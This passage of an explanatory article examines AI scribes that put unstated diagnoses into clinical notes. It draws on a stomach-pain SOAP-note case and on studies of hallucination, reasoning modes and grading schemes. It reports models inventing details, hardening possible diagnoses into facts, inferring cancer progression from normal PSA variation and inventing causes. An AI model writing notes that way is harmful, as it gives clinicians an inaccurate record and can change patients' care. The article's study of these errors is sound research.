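# Diagnoses nobody stated: unsupported clinical inference by language models

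## What does it mean for a model to record a diagnosis nobody stated?

Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now draft many of the notes doctors keep about their patients. Some drafts contain a diagnosis that neither the patient nor the doctor named. Often a competent clinician would accept the addition as the obvious reading of the case. In other drafts the addition is wrong, or is a reasonable guess recorded as fact, and either mistake can change a patient's care.

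### Clinical notes and the software that drafts them

A clinical note is a clinician's written record of an encounter with a patient, and it is used mainly for care. *Assessment and Standardization of Follow-Up Notes Among Healthcare Providers*, an audit at a Sudanese hospital, describes the follow-up note as the place where the next member of staff finds the patient's current state, active problems and treatment plan. Hospitals also use notes for research, auditing and accountability, according to *Evaluating Improvement in the Documentation of Patient Progress Notes*. Most people who later read a note were not present at the encounter.

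Many clinicians write in the SOAP format, which Larry Weed devised about fifty years ago. StatPearls (2024), a reference work for health professionals, describes its four parts:

- **Subjective**: what the patient reports, including symptoms, medical history and habits. It opens with a line giving the patient's age, sex and reason for coming.
- **Objective**: what the clinician observes or measures, such as vital signs, examination findings and laboratory results.
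- **Assessment**: the synthesis of the first two parts "to arrive at a diagnosis". Where several diagnoses are possible, the clinician lists them from most to least likely and explains the order. This list is the differential diagnosis.
- **Plan**: further tests, treatment, referrals and follow-up.

The Assessment is the part of the note where the clinician writes a conclusion. *Novel Note Templates to Enhance Signal and Reduce Noise in Medical Documentation* gives the example of a patient who reports a headache and poor sleep. The clinician finds normal vital signs and tender temples, then adds in the Assessment that the headache is likely due to stress and lack of sleep. Teachers train students to keep such conclusions separate from the patient's report and the clinician's observations. One piece of feedback in *Improving Medical Student Surgery Notes Through Near-Peer Targeted Education*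 reads, "Save your diagnosis for your assessment and plan!"

Clinicians who write their own notes can fill in the Assessment from memory, whether or not they stated their conclusion during the consultation. An AI scribe, which is software that transcribes a consultation and drafts a note from the transcript, has less information to draw on. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* lists other functions, including drafting letters, linking terms to clinical codes and retrieving information from the patient's health record. It tells organisations to make sure that users review and approve the output before anything further happens. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 28 percent of the US doctors who answered the question in early 2026 used AI for billing codes, medical charts or visit notes, up from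 21 percent in 2024.

If the doctor never says the diagnosis aloud, the transcript has plenty of material for the Subjective section of the note but perhaps nothing explicit for the Assessment. Under the Assessment heading, a model can write little, repeat the symptoms, or infer a diagnosis from the rest of the conversation.

*Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), published by the UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, treats a product as a medical device if its maker intends it to suggest diagnoses. A scribe intended only to summarise what doctor and patient discussed is not a medical device. Coding software also stays outside the device rules if it matches codes to terms that someone spoke and does not deduce diagnoses from implicit information. The classification depends on the maker's intention, as it appears in labelling, instructions and marketing. A stray diagnosis in a draft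 does not by itself turn a scribe into a medical device, although the MHRA expects makers to design against output that goes beyond the stated purpose.

### Terms

The *source* is the material the model writes from, such as a consultation transcript or a patient's earlier notes. *Faithfulness* is agreement between the model's text and that source, and a *hallucination* is content the source doesn't support. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez et al., 2020), which studied one-sentence summaries of news articles, calls a hallucination intrinsic when the model distorts information in the source, and extrinsic when the model adds information "not directly inferable" from it. In a clinical note, changing three weeks of pain to three months is an intrinsic hallucination, while adding a family history of diabetes when nobody mentioned diabetes is an extrinsic one.

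An *unstated diagnosis* is a diagnosis in the model's text that nobody names in the source. Calling a diagnosis unstated is not a criticism. Anyone who knows the medical synonyms can find one by comparing the two texts. An *unsupported diagnosis* is an unstated diagnosis that the source does not justify, or does not justify with the certainty the model expressed. Identifying one takes medical judgement, and people qualified to make that judgement can disagree.

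### A consultation about stomach pain

*Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava, Nema and colleagues, 2026) includes a full transcript and the SOAP note that a language model generated from it. The researchers work at Augnito Research, the research group of a medical speech software company.

A man comes in with about three weeks of burning pain in the middle of his upper stomach. It comes mostly after meals, sometimes wakes him at night and travels up into his chest. Antacids help briefly. He has some nausea but has not vomited, he swallows normally, and he has seen no blood or black stools. He may have lost a couple of pounds, which he puts down to avoiding food because eating hurts. For about six months he has taken 400 mg of ibuprofen nearly every day for a bad knee. He drinks a glass of wine most evenings, quit smoking about ten years ago, takes Zestril for high blood pressure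 and once got a rash from penicillin. His father had stomach problems, which the patient describes as ulcers.

The doctor presses on the man's abdomen and finds tenderness in the upper middle part but nothing else abnormal. When the patient asks whether it is serious, the doctor says they will need to do some tests, and orders blood tests and a breath test for *H. pylori*, explaining that this bacterium can cause ulcers. The doctor also stops the ibuprofen for now and starts a proton pump inhibitor, a drug that reduces stomach acid. The doctor tells the patient to eat smaller meals, drink less wine, avoid lying down after eating, and come back in four weeks, but never names a cause for the pain.

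Much of the generated note is plain translation into medical language. "Swallowing is fine" becomes a denial of dysphagia, and Zestril becomes lisinopril, the generic name of the same drug. Nobody need worry about those. Other lines depart from the conversation, most of them slightly:

| In the consultation | In the note | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody mentions an age | "54-year-old male" | Age added ("male" follows from the doctor's "Mr.") |
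| Pain "sometimes" wakes him | "frequently awakening him from sleep" | Higher frequency |
| Takes ibuprofen with food "sometimes, but not always" | "often without food" | Loose answer made firmer |
| Wine "most evenings" | One glass "nightly" | Higher frequency |
| Smoked for about fifteen years | "15 pack-year history" | Quantity added |
| Father had stomach problems, ulcers | Family history "significant for peptic ulcer disease" | Lay recollection turned into a named disease |
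| Nobody describes his general condition | "Alert, in no acute distress" | Finding added |
| Stop ibuprofen "for now" | "Discontinue ibuprofen immediately" | Temporary measure made open-ended |
| Return in four weeks, or sooner | Reassess in 4–8 weeks, and also follow up in four | Second interval added |
| Nobody mentions a specialist or endoscopy | Consider both if symptoms persist | Contingency plan added |
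| Penicillin rash; test for *H. pylori* | If positive, treat without penicillin | Consequence drawn from the allergy |

The smoking entry looks like a harmless conversion and is the easiest to miss. Pack-years measure total exposure by multiplying packs smoked per day by years of smoking, so fifteen years of smoking makes 15 pack-years only for someone who smoked one pack a day. At half a pack the figure is 7.5, and at two packs it is 30. The doctor never asked how much the man smoked, so the figure is based on an assumption that readers of the finished note can't see.

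The age has even less support. Notes conventionally open with the patient's age and sex, which may explain why the model gave an age at all. The age could be right, but nothing in the transcript supports or contradicts it.

"Alert, in no acute distress" is more debatable. A man who answers a dozen questions sensibly is alert. But a doctor judges distress by looking at the patient, and this doctor gives no opinion. Vachhani and colleagues accept the phrase as a standard summary for a patient with normal vital signs, but nobody in the transcript reads out a pulse, a temperature or a blood pressure.

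The advice to avoid penicillin is also an addition, and a useful one. The usual treatment for *H. pylori* includes amoxicillin, which is a penicillin, and the patient has reported a rash. The doctor didn't mention the connection, but few clinicians would object to finding it in the draft.

(The paper also has a table of individual claims from this case, and three items in it do not match the printed note: a family history of colorectal cancer, an allergy to sulfonamides, and the words "NSAID induced" after the ulcer diagnosis. NSAIDs are the class of painkillers that includes ibuprofen. The table may draw on a different draft.)

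### Three questions about the Assessment

The note's Assessment has four entries: peptic ulcer disease, "rule out H. pylori co-infection", gastroesophageal reflux disease (GERD, in which stomach acid rises into the gullet), and hypertension. It helps to ask three separate questions about each.

The doctor reads hypertension from the chart, and the patient confirms it. The doctor also names *H. pylori*, but only as something to test for. Nobody says that the patient has peptic ulcer disease or reflux disease (GERD), so these are the two unstated diagnoses. The word "ulcers" appears twice in the transcript, once about the patient's father and once about what the bacterium can cause, so a simple word search would wrongly suggest that someone had stated the ulcer diagnosis.

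A fair amount of evidence supports the ulcer and reflux diagnoses. For the ulcer, Vachhani and colleagues cite the ibuprofen, the pattern of symptoms, the family history and the order for an *H. pylori* test. For reflux, they cite the burning behind the breastbone and the symptoms at night. The advice against lying down after meals also suggests reflux.

Daily ibuprofen is evidence about what is wrong with the patient, because it can damage the stomach lining. The test order is evidence about what the doctor was thinking. It suggests that the doctor was considering an ulcer but had not decided whether the patient had one. Inflammation of the stomach lining without an ulcer could produce much the same complaints, and so could indigestion with no visible cause. Stopping the ibuprofen and reducing the acid would be sensible first steps for any of these conditions.

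A note may support "possible ulcer" without supporting "ulcer". People who label clinical text for research mark this difference by giving each condition an *assertion status*. *Developing a cardiovascular disease risk factor annotated corpus of Chinese electronic medical records* uses four: present, absent, possible, and not associated with the patient, as when the patient's brother has diabetes. Other schemes add statuses for past conditions, or for hypothetical ones that would matter only if something else happened. The stomach-pain note includes nearly all of these: hypertension is present, vomiting is absent, smoking is past, and *H. pylori* is possible. Peptic ulcer disease appears twice, once as the father's and once as the patient's.

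A *hedge* is a word or phrase, such as "possible", "likely" or "rule out", that marks a condition as merely possible. In this Assessment, only *H. pylori* has one. Peptic ulcer disease and GERD have none, and *Design of an extensive information representation scheme for clinical narratives* notes that a condition with no marker attached is probably, by implication, present. In a differential diagnosis, ulcer and reflux would be candidate explanations for one pain. Here they are separated by semicolons, with nothing to show that they are candidates, so they read as two diseases that the man has.

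*Hardening* means writing a possibility as an established fact. Vachhani and colleagues defend these diagnoses, but their arguments do not quite justify hardening them. Their example of an acceptable inference keeps the hedge, inferring "Likely PUD" (peptic ulcer disease) from burning pain and antacid use. They defend the GERD entry as a valid differential and elsewhere refer to "working diagnoses". These arguments support listing the diseases as candidates. However, the note's Plan is to await the *H. pylori* result, so an experienced reader might take the whole Assessment as provisional.

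Adding a hedge would not answer the first question either. *Geriatric syndromes extraction from discharge summaries* uses the label "suspected" for screening tests that need further investigation to confirm a diagnosis and for conditions that the document's writer suspects, but not for the labeller's own doubts. With an AI scribe, software writes the note and the doctor signs it. "Suspected peptic ulcer disease" would match the evidence in this transcript better, but it would still record a suspicion that the doctor never voiced. The doctor may well have held that suspicion, but only the doctor can confirm it, which is one reason the review before signing matters.

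### True and still unfaithful

Suppose the man has an endoscopy a month later and the specialist finds an ulcer. The entry "peptic ulcer disease" was therefore true when the model wrote it, but it still went further than the source. The transcript contains symptoms, a risk factor and a pending test, and the model stated as fact a diagnosis that was only a possibility on that evidence.

A note can also match what the doctor said and still be medically wrong. If the doctor had mistakenly said "you have an ulcer", a note recording an ulcer would be faithful to the conversation but false. Checking the note against the transcript would not reveal the doctor's mistake. A later endoscopy might, but it would not show whether the model had grounds for what it wrote.

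Researchers knew about true but unfaithful additions well before AI scribes were common. Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, call them factual hallucinations and say they could make a summary better. They were rare in the news summaries that Maynez and colleagues examined, where over 90 percent of the extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. That figure comes from older models writing about the news and should not be applied to clinical notes, where medical knowledge can make an addition like the penicillin warning quite safe.

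Some medical authors define hallucination by its effect on the reader's beliefs, without reference to the source. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) defines a medical hallucination as any case in which a model generates "misleading medical content". By that definition, an ulcer entry that endoscopy later confirms might not count, unless one considers its certainty misleading at the time. *AI hallucinations in medicine are more than made-up facts*, by the physician Bahamonde (2026), is closer to the three questions above. She objects that AI blurs the distinction between what someone observed, inferred and verified, and adds that unverified does not mean false.

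Even among researchers who compare the text with its source, small differences in how they define hallucination can change whether a diagnosis counts as one. Maynez and colleagues ask whether the added information can be directly inferred from the source. Vachhani and colleagues, summarising that work, describe extrinsic hallucination as information "not present in the source". The ulcer diagnosis is a hallucination under the second definition because the transcript does not state it. Under the first, the answer depends on whether an ulcer can be directly inferred from burning pain and daily ibuprofen, and clinicians and researchers disagree about that.

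## Why do general-purpose models go beyond what was said?

The model that wrote up the stomach-pain consultation recorded two diseases that the doctor never diagnosed. Language models also infer unsupported diagnoses from test results, add conditions to a case and supply causes that nobody mentioned. Much of the evidence concerns general-purpose models, which developers train on all kinds of text rather than specifically on medicine. Researchers have proposed several explanations, some much better supported than others.

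### What models add

*Beyond Literal Summarization* offers "heartburn" and "gastroesophageal reflux disease" as different wordings of "burning chest sensation" with the same meaning. That is right for heartburn, which describes the same complaint. It is doubtful for reflux disease, which is a claim about the cause, because a burning chest can also come from the heart. Clinicians go from symptom to diagnosis so often that the step is easy to overlook.

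Models can also infer too much from test results. In MDedge's *AI in Medicine*, a news article for doctors, the oncologist Ravi Parikh of Emory University describes trying out an AI tool that summarised his patients' histories. Within a week he noticed that it kept making the same mistake in men with prostate cancer. Doctors monitor that disease with a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), and the level naturally varies a little. When a result was slightly high but within normal variation, the tool recorded that the cancer had progressed. Parikh reviews all his notes after a visit, so he caught the mistake before it reached the chart, but he worries about what happens "if these mistakes go under the hood".

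The PSA figure itself was correct. The tool added only an interpretation, and since these men already had cancer, no new disease name appeared. A reviewer looking for unfamiliar diagnoses would have found nothing, yet "progression" is the kind of word that leads an oncologist to change a treatment. (This is one doctor's account, with no count of how often it happened.)

Drug names can mislead in the same way. If nobody had mentioned the stomach-pain patient's hypertension, his Zestril would have suggested it but not proved it, because doctors also prescribe the drug for heart failure.

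*Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *case expansion* for answers that keep to the patient's main problem but add diagnoses, comorbidities (other diseases present at the same time) or details of management. The researchers gave 60 written outpatient cases to 16 language models and had six physicians diagnose each case for comparison. The task was to diagnose and prescribe, so the models were supposed to infer.

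In one kidney case, the physicians focused on chronic nephritis, blood in the urine, chronic renal insufficiency and kidney damage from high blood pressure. GPT-5 added atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), high uric acid and a history involving anticoagulants (drugs that prevent blood clots). For a patient with a cough and a blocked feeling in the throat, Gemini 2.5 Pro added insomnia and included a sedative seed in the prescription to treat it.

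Xie and colleagues compared these additions with the physicians' answers, but that comparison doesn't show whether the additions were unsupported. The case records could include laboratory, ultrasound and electrocardiogram results, and a physician may have left out a minor finding. Another model, Doubao 1.6 Thinking, added "aortic valve calcification with mild regurgitation" to a case of palpitations, which reads more like a line from an ultrasound report than an invention.

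Three of the four models specialised in traditional Chinese medicine failed differently, by giving the same diagnosis to unrelated patients. BianCang diagnosed "Feiwei disease", a lung disorder in that tradition, in 42 of the 60 cases, including the kidney patient and a patient with metastatic breast cancer. HuatuoGPT-2 gave acute hepatitis with jaundice as the Western diagnosis in 17 cases, one of them a woman with delayed periods and polycystic ovary syndrome. The fourth specialised model, BenCao, which Xie's own team built on GPT-4o, outscored the physicians in 46 of 60 cases. Specialised training evidently guarantees neither success nor failure. The general-purpose models' additions at least suited the patient, which probably makes them harder to catch. Raised uric acid looks quite normal in a kidney patient, whereas any doctor would notice hepatitis in a woman who came about her periods.

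Models also invent causal links. *Beyond Literal Summarization* accepts "Peptic Ulcer Disease (NSAID induced)" as a valid inference in its table of claims from the stomach-pain case. With the words in brackets, the model attributes the ulcer to the ibuprofen, although the test result for *H. pylori*, the other common cause, was still pending.

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had doctors check notes that GPT-4 wrote from mock primary care consultations. The doctors marked 191 sentences as hallucinated, and 20 of these were errors of causality. One of the team's prompts told the model not to relate causes to medical conditions unless the physician had done so, which suggests the team had already run into the problem.

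Models also differ in how prone they are to turning a tentative diagnosis into a definite one. Xie and colleagues found that models tended to give more definitive answers than physicians, who more often planned to see the patient again and adjust. But ChatGPT frequently qualified its Western diagnoses with phrases such as "requiring further evaluation", and DeepSeek often listed several tentative diagnoses pending further tests.

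### Where the additions come from

Developers first train a model to predict text across an enormous collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. In medical writing, burning stomach pain, daily ibuprofen and the words "peptic ulcer disease" often appear together. So do kidney disease and raised uric acid, or atrial fibrillation and anticoagulants, and all four appear in GPT-5's version of the kidney case. When the source contains part of such a cluster, the rest becomes likely text, whether or not anyone has established it for this patient.

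Doctors use the same associations to diagnose, so this tendency is also part of what makes the models useful. But an association describes patients in general, so a doctor can use it to decide what to look for, but not as evidence that anyone found it. For clinical notes, the co-occurrence explanation is a conjecture. It fits the cases above, but so do other explanations. Researchers could test it directly by training copies of one model on texts that differ in how often two conditions appear together, then counting how often each copy adds the second condition to a note whose source mentions only the first.

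Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that pretraining leads to some false statements even when every training document is true. They compare writing with a simpler task, which is sorting statements into valid ones and errors when the test set contains half of each. A model that can't sort statements reliably can't write reliably either:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

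Here |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible but false ones, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. Both subtracted terms are usually small. Birthdays are the standard example. Each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, and no pattern connects a person to a date, so a model can't work out a birthday missing from its training text. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a model fresh from pretraining will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

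The age of 54 in the stomach-pain note is a bit like a birthday, since nothing in the consultation determines it. The ulcer is different because the symptoms do point towards it. The theorem covers only false statements, not entries that are true but unfaithful. Kalai and colleagues also set aside errors that nobody can judge from the prompt and response alone, and nobody can tell from those whether this man has an ulcer. So the proof helps to explain invented details, but it explains little about a plausible, unconfirmed diagnosis.

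The best-supported explanation concerns the examples from which a model learns to summarise. *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues, 2024) used pairs of texts from hospital records. In each pair, the source was the doctors' short account of the hospital stay, and the summary was the instructions a doctor wrote for the patient to take home.

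A doctor writing those instructions may know things that nobody documented, that appear elsewhere in the chart, or that changed just before the patient left. The summary therefore contains facts that its paired source lacks. Hegselmann and colleagues point out that this is common practice and usually not a mistake. But a model in training receives only the source and the summary, so training rewards it for including facts that the source does not contain.

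When the researchers removed the unsupported facts from a small set of training examples, models trained on the edited examples added fewer unsupported facts of their own. This is direct evidence for this cause, but the test covered all kinds of unsupported facts in summaries for patients, not diagnoses in particular.

Pairs of consultation transcripts and doctors' notes probably have the same flaw. It is likely to be worst in the Assessment section, where doctors can write conclusions they never said aloud. Training on many such pairs would teach a model to supply diagnoses that are missing from the transcript. It is hard to judge how far this applies to general-purpose models, because their developers rarely publish which clinical pairs, if any, they train on.

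After pretraining, developers refine a model's behaviour in post-training and measure progress with standard tests called benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because of how these tests are scored. Suppose a model puts the chance of an ulcer at 60 percent, and a test gives one point for the right diagnosis and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". Naming the ulcer earns 0.6 points on average, and "I don't know" earns none. Guessing would still score higher on average if the chance were only 1 percent.

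Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. Naming the ulcer at 60 percent confidence would then score an average of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points, so the model would do better to answer "I don't know". In a clinical note, the model could also write "possible ulcer", but right-or-wrong scoring gives no credit for expressing uncertainty.

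The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show that this scoring is why models guess. Kalai and colleagues support that claim with a survey of ten popular benchmarks, nine of which give no credit for "I don't know" and one of which gives partial credit. Applying the argument to clinical notes also assumes that a habit formed on exam questions carries over to writing up a consultation, which is plausible but remains a conjecture.

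Human preferences may also encourage models to go beyond what was said. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that the people who rate answers for post-training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that models learn to give such answers. However, Kalai and colleagues cite work in which training on human feedback reduced hallucinations, including common misconceptions. Both could be true, since such training could remove many false statements and still leave a model too sure of the rest.

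Models may also over-infer because developers and users want them to be helpful and complete. Instructions often ask for both completeness and restraint. Asgari and colleagues, for example, told GPT-4 in a single sentence to include all the relevant information and to leave out anything the transcript did not explicitly mention. In the comparison by Xie and colleagues, five senior experts who did not know who wrote each answer scored GPT-5 an average of 0.627 points higher than the physicians on a five-point scale, even though its answers included case expansion. Several models had their largest lead on medical advice, at more than a full point. If the people who rate answers during post-training have similar preferences, fuller answers will get higher ratings. But Xie and colleagues did not test whether the extra content caused the higher scores, so this explanation is also conjecture.

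Note templates may add to the pressure. A form with a heading for every item encourages an entry under each one, and a model trained on completed notes has had few examples of blank sections. Asgari and colleagues came close to testing this. In one experiment, GPT-4 filled in a fixed list of headings, including "Impression or clinical assessment". In a later one, they told it to leave out any section the transcript had no information for, and to label each problem as active, suspected, confirmed, past or unknown. Major hallucinations, those that could change diagnosis or treatment, fell from four to one across 25 notes.

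This only weakly supports the template explanation, because the numbers are tiny and the team also rewrote the template and added a page of style rules. Both prompts already allowed the model to write "not mentioned". The later prompt produced slightly more hallucinations than the team's original prompt, though most were minor.

### Does reasoning make it worse?

Many models can write out intermediate steps before they answer. A user can ask for these steps in the prompt (chain-of-thought prompting) or switch on a built-in reasoning mode. The extra steps might help a model detect that nobody confirmed the ulcer, but they might also give it more opportunities to make diagnoses.

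Faisal (2026), in *When Reasoning Hurts*, tested built-in reasoning on SOAP notes. Three models wrote notes from 326 dialogues, of which 250 were synthetic, 66 came from role-played visits and 10 from mock primary care consultations. Each model wrote every note four times, with reasoning on or off and with retrieval on or off. Retrieval here meant finding one similar dialogue in the same collection and showing the model that dialogue with its finished note, as an example of style. The composite score averages seven automatic measures of how closely a note resembles a reference note, and higher is better:

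| Model | Neither | Reasoning only | Retrieval only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.515 | 0.454 | 0.527 | 0.484 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.506 | 0.500 | 0.521 | 0.512 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.498 | 0.494 | 0.517 | 0.506 |

Reasoning clearly hurt GPT-5.4, whose score fell in all three collections, but made little difference to the other two models. Faisal also used two LLM judges, language models instructed to grade another model's text. GPT-5.4's average fell from 4.10 to 3.28 out of five with one judge and from 4.70 to 3.62 with the other. The size of the fall in the composite score is less certain than its direction, because GPT-5.4 lost most on the ten mock consultations, which carry a third of the weight because each collection counts equally.

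Retrieving an example note slightly raised every model's composite score. For GPT-5.4 without reasoning, though, one judge scored the notes slightly lower with the example and the other slightly higher. Some of the gain may just come from models imitating more closely how the reference notes look.

None of this measures unsupported diagnoses. An extra diagnosis is a few words in a long note and would hardly move the composite, so a fall of 0.06 probably reflects something broader, such as missing content or a different format. Adding a diagnosis that nobody stated in the dialogue can even raise the composite if the reference note contains it. Faisal also instructed the models, in all four conditions, not to infer or invent diagnoses and to write "No information provided" where the dialogue lacked the relevant information, so the experiment can't show what the models do without these instructions.

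Faisal does not break the scores down by SOAP section, so any effect on the Assessment is unknown. But the judges were told to list the hallucinated claims in each note. If Faisal kept those lists, someone could count the unsupported diagnoses with reasoning on and off without rerunning the experiment.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, tested 95 models on 87 tasks built from real clinical text in nine languages. The tasks included extracting information, classifying diseases and answering questions. Each model did each task twice, once when prompted for the answer alone and once when prompted to reason step by step. With reasoning, 82 of the 95 models (86.3 percent) did worse. Stronger models generally lost less. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 44.8 to 43.3 out of 100 and GPT-4o from 44.2 to 40.7, while some weaker models lost more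 than eight points. Most of the 13 models that improved gained less than a point.

Two of the follow-up analyses are more relevant to over-inference. Wu and colleagues used software to identify the medical concepts in each source record and in the model's written reasoning. The more the two sets overlapped, the better the model performed and the less reasoning hurt its performance. So reasoning that introduced conditions from outside the record tended to accompany wrong answers. This is a correlation, and a model that has misunderstood a record might well both introduce outside conditions and answer incorrectly.

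In the other analysis, an LLM judge looked for hallucinations in the reasoning of four models on three tasks, two of them diagnostic. Hallucination rates ranged from 7.7 percent for GPT-4o to 27.5 percent for Me-LLaMA-70B, a medical model. Wu and colleagues define a hallucination as a claim that neither the input nor medical knowledge supports, so the judge may not have counted some plausible diagnoses that were never stated. A clinical expert who reviewed a sample agreed with 97 percent of the judge's hallucination flags, and also noticed models treating past conditions as current. This error of assertion status would matter in a clinical note, although here it occurred in the models' reasoning rather than in a finished document.

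Asking a model to reason may have quite different effects from switching on its reasoning mode. Wu and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B with its built-in thinking mode on and off. With the answer-only prompt, it scored much higher with thinking on (40.0) than off (33.9). Adding the step-by-step prompt while thinking was on lowered the score to 37.1. On these tasks, the harm came from the prompt, not from reasoning itself. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a company article, also reports that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than earlier models, "especially when reasoning", though that claim is about general use.

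Asgari and colleagues tried a chain-of-thought prompt that made GPT-4 extract a list of facts from the transcript before writing a clinical note. Compared with an earlier structured prompt, major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25 across the 25 notes, minor ones rose from 5 to 29, and major omissions roughly doubled. One possible reason is that a fact loses its context when it becomes an item on a list. "Dad had ulcers" and "test for a bacterium that can cause ulcers" might both become "ulcers", and the list would no longer show whose they were or whether anyone had confirmed them. Asgari and colleagues did not test that explanation. Their study and those by Faisal and by Wu and colleagues also did not report how many unsupported diagnoses the finished notes contained with and without reasoning, so a link between reasoning and over-inference has not yet been shown.

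## When is an unstated diagnosis a fair inference, and when is it an error?

Almost everyone agrees that an AI scribe may write "dysphagia" when a patient describes trouble swallowing, and that it should not invent an allergy. People disagree about diagnoses like the ulcer in the stomach-pain note, which the evidence suggested but the doctor never named. Under *literal grounding*, the scribe leaves such a diagnosis out, while under the *inference-aware* position it writes the diagnosis down, as a clinician would. *Labelled inference* is a compromise in which the scribe may suggest the diagnosis if the note marks it as inferred and a clinician confirms it.

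### The case for leaving it out

A model that follows literal grounding adds nothing to what the source contains. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), which studied how AI-written notes affect the models that read them later, applied this rule in a prompt for summarising a patient's chart. The prompt told the model not to "add diagnoses, interpretations, causal explanations, or degrees of certainty" that were missing from the notes. If the notes hedged a finding, the summary had to hedge it in the same way. A scribe with these instructions might summarise the stomach-pain consultation as "upper abdominal pain, cause not stated; *H. pylori* test pending; hypertension".

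One argument for this is that software can't be legally accountable for a diagnosis. CMS and NCHS's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026), the US rules for turning diagnoses into codes, uses "provider" to mean a practitioner who is "legally accountable for establishing the patient's diagnosis". And if the doctor had not reached a diagnosis by the end of the visit, an Assessment without one is accurate and shows the next doctor that the question is still open.

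An unstated diagnosis can also mislead later readers of the chart. Someone who opens it six months later finds "peptic ulcer disease" listed the same way as "hypertension". The hypertension came from the chart and the patient, and the ulcer came from a model's guess, but the reader will reasonably take both as a colleague's conclusions. The doctor's signature covers the whole note, so it doesn't show whether the doctor considered the ulcer and agreed or didn't notice it.

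Literal grounding is also fairly easy to check, because a reviewer mostly has to compare two texts. Wu and colleagues used such a rule in the scoring guide for their study of step-by-step reasoning, where it is stricter than their general definition of hallucination. A response that cites a diagnosis absent from the input counts as hallucinated. A response passes only if its claims quote or faithfully paraphrase the input and are medically sound.

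Australia's medical device regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), draws a similar line to decide which products need approval, not what makes a good note. A scribe is not a medical device if it only records, transcribes and translates conversations, without adding content "not explicitly stated by the health professional". One that generates clinical conclusions or assessments probably is. The rule does show that many scribes are officially limited to what was stated, but they may not keep to that limit in practice. *TGA weighs in on AI discussions*, an article from the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners (RACGP), quotes a TGA review in which users said that scribes frequently propose diagnoses beyond the one the clinician gave.

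### The case for writing it down

Doctors don't say everything they conclude. They may avoid naming a disease in front of a worried patient, or think the diagnosis too obvious to mention. A note limited to what they said aloud can therefore omit the reason for everything in the Plan.

In *One note in three*, an audit of three commercial scribes, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) describe a consultation in which the clinician told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis. The scribe's note included the resulting advice but not the diagnosis, so the Plan had no documented reason. Literal grounding would have kept that diagnosis, since the clinician said it. But when a doctor doesn't state the diagnosis, a strictly literal note has the same gap, and the next clinician has to work out why the patient is taking the drugs.

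*Beyond Literal Summarization* also argues that if a test counts every inferred diagnosis as a hallucination, developers will train their models to stop inferring, because developers improve whatever their tests reward. The resulting notes may be faithful to the transcript but "clinically incomplete and potentially dangerous". Such tests would also make models look worse than they are, which could lead a hospital to reject a useful product.

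In *EarlyDx* (2026), a benchmark in which models generate diagnoses for emergency department patients from their notes, only 43 percent of the diagnoses that the evidence supported appeared by name in the notes. A model had to infer the other 57 percent. The researchers identified named diagnoses by string matching, which can miss synonyms and abbreviations, so the share not stated in any form is probably lower than 57 percent.

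The results are less encouraging about letting models infer diagnoses. Without training for the task, models found 37 to 65 percent of the named diagnoses, but general-purpose models found only 9 to 31 percent of the unnamed ones, and medical models 3 to 6 percent. A clinician who attempted the same task found 45 percent of the named diagnoses and 48 percent of the unnamed ones. This suggests that much of the models' apparent diagnostic skill is copying diagnoses that are already named. These percentages don't count wrong diagnoses that the models added, so they don't measure how often an inferred diagnosis in a note would be an error. Still, they are a reason to be cautious about claiming that a model infers as a clinician would.

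### Five tiers and two judges

Vachhani and colleagues turn the inference-aware position into a scheme for grading notes. They sort the claims in a note into five tiers, the second of which has two parts:

| Tier | Type | Source | Note | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct statement | "I have a headache" | Headache | Supported |
| 2a | Paraphrase | Pain after every meal | Postprandial pain | Supported |
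| 2b | Brand or generic name | Glucophage | Metformin | Supported |
| 3 | Inference | Burning upper stomach pain, antacid use | "Likely PUD" (peptic ulcer disease) | Supported |
| 4 | Speculated overreach | "No family history" | Family history of diabetes | Hallucinated |
| 5 | Contradiction | Patient denies alcohol | Alcohol-related entry | Hallucinated |

The important boundary is between tier 3, which covers reasoning from symptoms to a possible diagnosis, and tier 4, which covers information with "no inferential basis whatsoever". These definitions leave a large gap. For example, three weeks of pain and a couple of lost pounds are weak evidence of stomach cancer, but they are some basis for inferring it, so the inference isn't tier 4. Yet few doctors would want to find it in the Assessment as a diagnosis. The tier 4 example doesn't help to locate the boundary because it belongs in tier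 5. The patient reports no family history, which contradicts the entry about diabetes.

To test the scheme, the team used a language model to write SOAP notes from 100 anonymised consultation transcripts in cardiology, dermatology, family medicine and other specialties. Under two sets of instructions, an LLM judge listed the facts in each transcript, listed the claims in the note, and decided whether the facts supported each claim.

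The first set was literal, with a prompt that called the judge a "medical fact checker" and included instructions to mark as hallucinated any claim containing something not directly stated in the conversation.

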